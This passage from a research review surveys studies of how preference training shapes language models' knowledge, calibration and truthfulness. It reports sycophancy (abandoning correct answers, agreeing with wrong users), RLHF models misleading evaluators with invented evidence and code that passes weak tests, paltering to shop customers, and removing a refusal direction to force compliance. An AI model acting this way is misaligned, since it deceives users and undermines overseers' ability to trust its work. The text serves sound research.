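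To test whether the models used the direction, Du and colleagues added it to a model's activations to make false statements look true, and subtracted it to make true ones look false. They measured the probability of answering TRUE minus the probability of answering FALSE. The score was the fraction of the distance to a completely confident wrong answer that the edit covered. For example, if the edit raised the difference for false statements from −0.8 to 0.7, it covered 1.5 of a possible 1.8 and scored 0.83. In Llama's Instruct model, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, and the Instruct model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88.

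So when the chat model judges statements, it still uses something that the base model already had. How to interpret this depends partly on the prompts used to find the direction, which Du and colleagues describe in two ways. In the main text, the prompts include examples that lead the model to answer TRUE or FALSE, but in the appendix they contain only the statement. The direction might partly reflect which word the model is about to produce if the prompts included the examples, and is more likely to reflect the statement's truth if they didn't.

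### What later training adds

Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. They removed it to make a model comply with harmful requests and added it to make the model refuse harmless ones. The results for Llama's Instruct model depended on which model the direction came from:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
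|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, although the base model refused 21% of harmful requests. The model with only instruction tuning refused 99%, and its direction mostly worked in the Instruct model. Imitating example refusals can apparently produce most of this change without any preference training.

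Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, searched for differences between a base model and its chat version without choosing a topic in advance. They used a crosscoder, a network that breaks down the two models' activations on the same text into a shared list of features. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If its direction in the base model has a length of zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

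In the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the usual kind of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them weren't specific to it. The crosscoder's training penalizes long directions, which can shrink a weak feature in the base model to nothing. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. Earlier comparisons that treated all these features as specific to the chat model would have overstated how many features later training creates.

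A different training method, which keeps only the most active features, mostly avoided these errors. Many of the remaining features were about conducting a conversation. They responded to requests the model should refuse, questions about the model's own feelings, instructions about length, and missing information. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the reply.

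To test whether these features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with those of the unaltered chat model. At the start of a reply, adding the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. The crosscoder's complete set of features closed only 59% of the gap over full replies, so this method misses much of what changed.

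One of the features became active when a user said something false. A chatbot needs such a feature to correct people, and the feature can work only if the model has information about what is true. Later training may have put older knowledge to a new use, or it may have created a new representation. A crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text. Gemma's chat version had also been through more than one kind of later training, and Minder and colleagues study their combined effect, so the experiment can't show which kind produced the feature.

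### Preference training without instruction tuning

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, avoided this problem by applying DPO directly to a base model, GPT-2 medium. To make the model less toxic, they generated 24,576 pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic, and trained it to prefer the ordinary one. Training needed only about 6,000 of the pairs.

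Before training GPT-2 on preferences, Lee and colleagues found the parts of the network that produce toxic language. Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of units, and an active unit adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, which makes certain words more likely. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and picked the 128 vectors whose directions were most similar to the probe's. Many of these vectors promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting one of them lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305.

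DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Every group of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. Many tiny changes across the layers together shifted the activations away from the region that triggers the toxic units. The units were active less often but would still promote the same words if triggered. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating them.

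This is what the two-source view predicts. The training affected when the model used something it had learned from web text, but didn't erase it. If preference training works the same way on facts, a chatbot that learned from evaluators to recommend tilting the head back for a nosebleed could still contain the correct advice.

But the experiment doesn't establish that. Toxicity is a way of talking, and a model can avoid it without changing what it represents about the world. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, and a program produced the preference pairs, so no person's opinion was involved. A longer training run on harder comparisons might change the parameters more.

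DPO also made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 21.7 to 23.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Instruction tuning can't explain the increase.

### Worse at predicting text

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss in much larger chatbots. They compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with versions trained with RLHF or a similar method. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news and conversations with chatbots. The preference-trained models were consistently worse at predicting the text, even on conversations like those used in their training.

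Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, in case the chatbots still had the ability and just weren't using it, but the chatbots still did worse. They also tested how well the models predicted the last word of a story passage, which usually requires reading the whole passage. This test ignores exact probabilities and counts how many wrong words a model ranks above the right one.

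| Llama 2 model | Right on first guess | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Their explanation is that a chatbot has to make its own later text predictable. A base model chooses each word partly at random, and a single odd choice can send the rest of the text in another direction. This is fine for imitating the web, where texts vary widely, but bad for writing a long answer that must still be good at the end. A chatbot can lower that risk by choosing phrases it can reliably continue from.

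Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans. To find them, they generated 100 replies to each of 80 prompts and lined the replies up with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. They counted a passage as an anchor span if it was at least 30 characters long and appeared in the same place in at least a fifth of the replies. When they asked the 70B chat model about the differences between Python and JavaScript, its replies shared several long phrases word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base model's replies had no such structure.

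On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens (words or parts of words) appeared in 60% of a preference-trained chat model's replies to the same prompt. The researchers had adjusted the sampling to give the chat and base models a similar variety of short phrases, so lower variety overall doesn't fully explain the repetition. When writing, the chat models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the chat models' predictions were slightly less certain than the base models'.

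These results are consistent with planning, and linear probes gave some further support. Probes predicted tokens one to three steps ahead more accurately from the 7B chat model's activations than from the base model's. But repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not the model planned it. If evaluators like certain phrases, reweighting a base model's answers will make those phrases common without any planning. Instruction tuning could contribute too, because a model that imitates thousands of similar demonstrations may pick up their stock phrases. Li and colleagues didn't test a model with only instruction tuning, so their experiment can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

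### A worse model of the world, or a narrower output?

Li and colleagues describe what the model loses as "world modeling", by which they mean predicting what comes next in any document. This differs from representing how things are, because a document can contain mistakes and a good predictor has to predict those mistakes too.

Suppose a base model predicting the text of a home-remedies thread about nosebleeds assigns a probability of 0.5 to the advice to tilt the head back, and the chatbot assigns it 0.05. When the thread does contain that advice, the chatbot's prediction is ten times worse. But the chatbot may have the same information as the base model about how to stop a nosebleed, and may only have become less likely to continue the thread as its contributors would.

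Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. A model's average prediction error is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If a base model matched those frequencies perfectly, any reweighting by evaluators' preferences would make it worse at predicting the same text, even if it kept every fact it had learned. Real base models are imperfect, but they are close enough to the best their training could find that most changes will make their predictions worse.

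The test that counts wrong guesses rules out one simple version of this explanation, that preference training only made a model more confident in the words it already favoured. That would have left the order of its guesses unchanged, but the order got worse. Reweighting could still be responsible, because it can move a word that evaluators like above one that is more common in stories. The 70B chat model also lost only about one percentage point of first-guess accuracy, which doesn't suggest that it had become much worse at following a story.

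Further training didn't close the gap, which is stronger evidence of a real loss. If the old ability were intact but hidden, we might expect some training on ordinary text to bring it back. But the base models got the same training and started ahead, which could also explain the remaining gap. Li and colleagues claim only that the ability isn't trivial to recover, and leave open whether it is still in the chatbot's parameters.

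The results from Du and colleagues favour the explanation that the model's output became narrower, since a model that had lost much of its knowledge should be worse at separating true statements from false ones. But they tested common facts, and rarer knowledge might be easier to lose. They also used newer models than the ones whose text prediction got worse. A better experiment would test one model's text prediction and its internal representations of both common and obscure facts, before and after preference training alone.

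The loss could also affect some kinds of information more than others. For example, if training makes a chatbot worse at continuing a thread full of bad medical advice, the chatbot may have lost some information about popular mistakes but kept its information about medicine.

### Confidence after preference training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Calibration is a kind of knowledge about how reliable the model's other knowledge is. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report measured calibration on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after further training.

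A model can become overconfident without losing any facts. Suppose it answers a set of two-choice questions, gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 each time, and is right 60% of the time. If training raises that probability to 0.9 without changing which answer is on top, the model is still right 60% of the time, but its confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

More recent work tries to explain how preference training changes a model's confidence, or to repair the damage. Du and colleagues tested one possible mechanism, a small group of "entropy neurons" that make a model more or less certain without changing which word it ranks first. The base and later models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) starts from the premise that preference training can substantially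 alter a model's confidence, and proposes a way to recalibrate the model afterwards.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain the change by comparing what each kind of training rewards. Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Reinforcement learning rewards it for producing high-scoring answers, so even a small advantage in score can push an answer's probability towards 1. DPO rewards it for widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, whatever their actual frequencies. This account of reinforcement learning leaves out the drift penalty, which would stop the sharpening at a point that depends on $\beta$, so it describes training with a weak penalty better than training with a strong one.

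Xie and colleagues also measured the calibration of five open models on seven tasks, such as general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. For tasks with free-form answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 11 percentage points for GLM-4 9B to 26 for Gemma 3 4B. The gap also varied a lot between tasks for the same model. GLM-4's was under four points on three tasks and more than 31 points on trivia questions without supporting text. They didn't test the base versions of these models, so the figures alone don't show how much later training contributed to the gaps.

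For a more direct test, they trained copies of Qwen3 4B, a small chat model from Alibaba, on the same tasks using imitation of correct answers, reinforcement learning or DPO. Imitation reduced the average calibration gap from 16.3 points to 3.4, while the other two methods made confidence less reliable. Because each copy received only one kind of training, this separates the effect of DPO from that of instruction tuning better than most comparisons do. But the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the training data came from benchmarks with known answers instead of from human ratings. The experiment therefore shows how the DPO method affects confidence, but provides little evidence about the effect of people's opinions.

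The overconfident models still had useful information about their own mistakes. Before the extra training, Qwen3's stated probabilities were badly wrong, yet in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one higher confidence about 81% of the time. Imitation raised this to about 88%. Xie and colleagues trained the model on the same kinds of task that they tested, including judging whether an answer was correct, so it may have learned something new about its reliability on those tasks.

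## When truth and approval come apart, which does the model follow?

Researchers test whether a chatbot follows truth or approval by looking at cases where people approve of a false answer. If the chatbot gives that answer, it may lack the right information and be producing something that sounds plausible, or it may have the information and say something else because people like that better.

### More convincing, but hardly more accurate

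Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only at persuading people that it has done the task. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

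The researchers started with 7-billion-parameter models already trained to imitate example answers. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was specific to the task and trained on judgments from people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The other was general and trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

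For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with an evaluator's verdicts almost as strongly as another evaluator's verdicts did (0.59 against 0.63).

New evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programming answers and had ten minutes per question, during which they could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

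| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. If the share of correct programs had stayed the same, the figures would imply that almost all of the 14-point rise in approval came from programs that didn't work. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

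The evaluators tried just as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, but the errors had become harder to find. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards they consistently supported the wrong answer, and evaluators found the invented evidence more convincing. Programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to spot.

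These results fit the theory that partly informed evaluators reward what looks good to them. They also suggest that careful evaluators are not enough, because the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model were told to do their best and had as much time as they wanted. But the reward model learned from only about 8,500 of those judgements, so some of the fault may be that it imitated them poorly. The programming reward also involved no opinions during training. The model learned to satisfy weak tests, which the researchers chose because people use such tests.

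### The same training with a correct reward

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test in the benchmark. Correctness rose on both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators judged answers to 160 of the original questions and accepted wrong ones much less often than after training on the stand-in rewards.

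The reading model's arguments were mostly unconvincing because the training did not reward good arguments. Evaluators often said they were unsure, even though the model chose the right answer more often. Their confidence in programs became a better predictor of whether the code worked.

This comparison shows that the same training method could have made the models more accurate, but the reward in the main experiment didn't distinguish right answers from convincing ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the models already had the necessary information, because the correct reward could have taught them something new.

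The experiment also doesn't show that the persuasive models had information that their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues trained a probe to detect incorrect programs from the model's activations. The same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but on the RLHF model it did little better than chance. The RLHF model may have had no information about which of its programs were wrong, since a small model can learn what a convincing solution looks like without being able to solve the problem. The probe's failure can't establish this, though.

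### Giving up a correct answer

Researchers can more easily show that a chatbot has the right information if it first gives the right answer and then abandons it. They study this switch as a form of sycophancy, saying what the listener wants to hear at the expense of accuracy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked factual questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chatbots sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, even when they had said they were highly confident. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when users suggested a wrong answer, even though they added that they weren't sure.

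The clearest case involved 15 famous poems. The researchers first checked that each chatbot could name the poets. They then asked the chatbots to analyze each poem, but attributed the poem to someone else. The chatbots often repeated the wrong name without correcting it, even though they could give the right one when asked directly.

A chatbot is sometimes right to change its answer after a challenge. The user may know something it doesn't, and a chatbot that is right 60% of the time should take objections seriously. Someone who asks for an analysis of a poem may not want a discussion of who wrote it. The results are most troubling when the user offers no evidence and the chatbot had good reason to be confident.

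### Do people reward agreement?

All five chatbots had been through preference training, but this doesn't show that it made them sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

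Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people were also more likely to prefer truthful answers, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Training on this data would therefore push a model somewhat toward both agreeing with users and being accurate.

The researchers also tested truth against approval directly, by comparing answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the model's bias toward falsehood, because the endorsements were persuasive and the brief corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsements, but for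 the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. People without internet access also usually preferred the fuller corrections, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

The researchers then measured how this affects the answers a reward model selects. They told a model to agree with each misconception, generated 4,096 answers and used the reward model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so for many of these misconceptions the reward model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

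More recent measurements suggest that people's preference for agreement is weaker than this might imply, and that it varies with how developers collect the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from agreement with claims that needed correction. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

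| Kind of comparison | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment, from five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims by the user | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the reward for agreement went to answers that agreed with something true. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement much more when a user's factual claim was correct than when a user's claim about morals or relationships was wrong. Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement more when the claim about morals or relationships was wrong.

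Rewarding a model only for justified agreement can still teach it to always agree. Suppose users are right in 90 of 100 conversations about first aid, and evaluators reward agreement in those 90 and disagreement in the other 10. A model that always agreed would earn the reward 90 times. To earn it all 100 times, a model would have to recognise when users were wrong, for instance when one of them recommends tilting the head back for a nosebleed. Whether training favours always agreeing depends on how easily the model can recognise such errors, and on how many examples require it to.

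AI judges can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models using scoring instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony, which they chose because judges seemed likely to confuse them with agreement. After 1,000 steps, these models agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down the same values. When the values were chosen at random, emphasizing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

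### Sycophancy before any preferences

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One of their tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user objected:

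| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The base models gave up correct answers most often, although no evaluator had rewarded them for agreeing. This may be because people in much human writing concede when told "that's wrong", which would make giving in a good prediction of the text. Base models also produce more garbled replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

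A second test measured how often models took the user's side on politics, philosophy and language research, and a third measured flattering or evasive personal advice. Instruction tuning usually caused a large increase in sycophancy on these two tests. Across all three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The largest increase was 7.2 points, when Tülu 3 became more likely to share users' opinions.

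After preference training, OLMo 3 went through a stage that rewarded it for results that were checked for correctness. Its tendency to side with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points, the biggest late increase. Rewarding correct results evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will answer independently of users' opinions when a question has no answer key.

This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models. But all three are small, and preferences may have influenced them indirectly. Other chatbots wrote much of the text used to instruction-tune the three models, and those chatbots had been through preference training. A model that imitates their answers could learn to please people without being rewarded for it.

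Information about the user can also make a chatbot more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on claims that called for some correction or caution. Adding a description of the user immediately before the claim raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The models received no training between the two conditions, so the increase came from how they used the description.

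### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

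OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The 2025 GPT-4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

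The same preference for agreeable answers also affected the checks before release, which made the model's sycophancy hard to see. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions.

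This case involved a widely used product and real feedback, which the experiments on small models lack. But it is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and didn't publish tests that separated their effects.

OpenAI first tried to repair the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. OpenAI wrote that it did this to reduce much of the harm quickly, before it restored the older model. If the new instructions worked as intended, the updated model could behave less sycophantically without retraining. That would suggest the update had made sycophancy the model's most likely behaviour without removing its ability to behave otherwise.

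### Indifference to truth

Many of these cases fit what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever will make the right impression, true or false. If an anxious parent asked about a nosebleed, a liar who knew that leaning forward was right would recommend something else, but a bullshitter would recommend whatever sounded reassuring.

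In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which is speech indifferent to truth. In "hard" bullshit, the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what he or she is doing.

This differs from the approval-only view, though the two seem close, because Frankfurt's speaker may know the truth and not care about it. If a chatbot's statements don't depend on what is true, it might have no representation of the truth, or it might have one that doesn't affect what it says. To find out which, researchers have to measure what information the chatbot has separately from what it claims.

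In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to test this with a simulated online shop. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks for a particular feature. The assistant also has a list of each product's features. The researchers altered the entry for the cheapest product so that the feature was present, absent or not mentioned, which gave 3,600 scenarios. They compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. A separate language model judged what the assistant had claimed.

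| Requested feature in the assistant's list | Llama 3 8B claims it is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The results for Llama 2 7B were similar. In one conversation, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, Llama 3 recommended the cheapest machine whose entry listed one. Afterwards, it recommended a cheaper machine whose entry didn't specify the filter type, saying the machine "may meet your requirement".

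Evaluators gave more than 80% of the new answers the highest rating. But the answers more often misled customers by saying true things and leaving out important ones, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. The loss to the customer associated with paltering also nearly doubled.

The four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted became 8 to 10 percentage points more common in their broader set of 2,400 scenarios, which included financial and medical advice. In the shop, they became 27 to 58 points more common, so the large effect there may depend on the model selling something to a customer who can't check its claims.

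### Did the model still know?

To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model whether the product had the feature and told it to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no. They took the probability of "yes" as its belief, and compared this with what the assistant had told the customer. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. If the assistant claims a feature exactly when it believes the feature is there, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it always claims the opposite of what it believes, $r$ is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar also depends on the truth. If its claims have nothing to do with its beliefs, the index is 1.

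After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. The model's claims that a feature was present increased most where it had given that a low probability. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

The belief question is about the same fact as the sales talk, but offers no reward for pleasing a customer. If a model answers "no" to the researcher and "yes" to the customer, it had the information and told the customer something else. This is stronger evidence than Wen and colleagues could get from wrong answers alone.

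But the question only tests whether the model can read a list. The relevant fact is in the prompt, so a correct answer is weak evidence about what the model learned in pre-training or whether RLHF preserves it. When the list doesn't mention the feature, the right answer is "I don't know", but the forced choice doesn't allow it. A probability near 0.5 could then reflect either sensible uncertainty or confusion about the question. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

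The model's answer to the belief question is also behaviour, so RLHF might have changed how the model answers numbered questions, not only how it talks to customers. Researchers could avoid some of this problem by reading the activations directly, for example with a truth direction found before the training.

The index also doesn't separate indifference from bias. Suppose an assistant gives each of 50 products a 90% chance of having a feature, and each of 50 others a 10% chance. It truthfully says that the first 50 have the feature, lies that 40 of the others do, and says that the last ten don't. The correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 0.33, so the index is 0.67, which suggests considerable indifference. Yet the assistant never denies a feature it believes is there, so its beliefs still affect what it says. The shop results have the same pattern. After RLHF, Llama 3 claimed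 the feature 98% of the time when it was present and 68% when it was absent, so its claims still depended on the facts, though much less than before.

Some of the reported values need particular caution. On the broader scenarios, Liang and colleagues give GPT-4o mini a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952. Their formula gives 0.52 for that correlation and 0.952 only for one a tenth the size, so one of the figures must be wrong. GPT-4o's figures have the same mismatch. They also included only scenarios with the unfavourable information in the prompt. If a model believes nearly every statement it is tested on, its beliefs hardly vary, and a correlation with them can be close to zero however honest the model is. The shop comparison before and after RLHF doesn't depend on these values, and the table of claims supports its main result without any index.

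### Preference training that made answers more accurate

InstructGPT is the best-known early example of preference training that went together with more truthful answers. Ouyang and colleagues reported that it made up less than GPT-3 when summarizing a text, and that its answers on TruthfulQA were both truthful and informative about twice as often. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, so a model that had only learned to repeat popular beliefs should do badly on it.

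The contractors' demonstrations could partly explain this gain, as they could the reduction in invented details. The gain is still evidence against the idea that preference training always makes a model less truthful. InstructGPT's evaluators had instructions to consider truthfulness, and they could recognize many of the errors.

Later researchers changed the source of the preferences. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues generated several answers to the same question, broke them into individual claims and checked the claims automatically against Wikipedia. In each pair of answers, they treated the one with the larger share of correct claims as preferred, then trained Llama 2 on the pairs with DPO. On topics it hadn't seen in this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama 2's chat version in biographies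 and 40% lower in medical answers. The chat version had also been trained on preferences, through RLHF, so the kind of preference made a large difference.

These preferences came from checking claims, so they are closer to a reward based on checked outcomes than to human approval. They show that the format of preference training does not prevent a model from being accurate.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia. They estimated the model's confidence in each claim from how consistently it answered when asked repeatedly, and preferred answers made up of high-confidence claims. Accuracy also improved here. The preferences came from the model's own answers, so training added no new facts. The model must already have had information about which of its claims were likely to be right, and training made it rely on that information more. This is what the two-source view predicts,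 and it means preference training can help make a model truthful.

In a study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues found that choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model made a chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat misattributions and to bias its feedback towards what the user liked. The same reward model could therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on how the developers used it and which answers it had to choose from.

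### What an answer reveals about knowledge

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to stop a nosebleed, and it recommends leaning forward. The parent replies that everyone in the family tilts the head back, and the chatbot agrees that this is better. If the chatbot reliably gives its first answer when the question is reworded in many ways, it has usable information about the recommended treatment. Its second answer shows that a user's opinion can override that information. Neither answer shows when the chatbot acquired the information. Finding out would require comparing the chatbot with its base model.

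A chatbot that recommended tilting the head back for a nosebleed in every conversation would be harder to interpret. It might have learned only the folk remedy, or preference training might have made the right answer too rare to appear. Researchers could try other prompts, or briefly train it to answer correctly on medical questions that don't mention nosebleeds. If it then recommended leaning forward, it had probably learned the right answer already. If it didn't, the information could still be present in a form that neither method could detect.

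Correct answers also leave open whether the chatbot follows the facts or informed opinion, because most tests of truthfulness give both the same score.

The chatbot may also agree with a mistaken user for more than one reason. It might estimate what this parent wants to hear and say that. Or it might have a general habit of giving in when someone objects, as the base models did in Yang and colleagues' tests, without estimating what would please the person.

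## Do models represent their evaluators?

The approval-only view predicts that a preference-trained chatbot will have internal states that represent what its evaluators want, such as an estimate of what a worried parent hopes to hear.

### Estimating a reward from activations

One way to search for such states is to train a model on a reward that researchers know exactly. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023) used RLHF to train three small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Each text's reward was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, limited to between −10 and +10. "Great" is rated 3.1 and "bad" is rated −2.5, so the researchers could check whether a trained model's activations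 reflected these values.

They use the term "learned feedback pattern" for whatever RLHF changes in a model's activations that helps it earn reward. To estimate these patterns, they took the five layers whose parameters had changed most and broke their activations down into simpler features. They then compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" or "awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the estimated reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the estimate for "awful". They trained a probe to predict these estimates and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

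| Model | Rank correlation with true ratings | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.04 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.09 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.02 | 76% | 84% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the probe put the words in the right order, and 0 would mean no relation. Only the result for Pythia 160M was statistically significant, and it was weak. For GPT-Neo, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although people had rated it 2.7. The probe predicted values better for words the trained model used often, so the models may never have learned the rewards for rarer words. The probe may also have been too simple to recover such detailed values.

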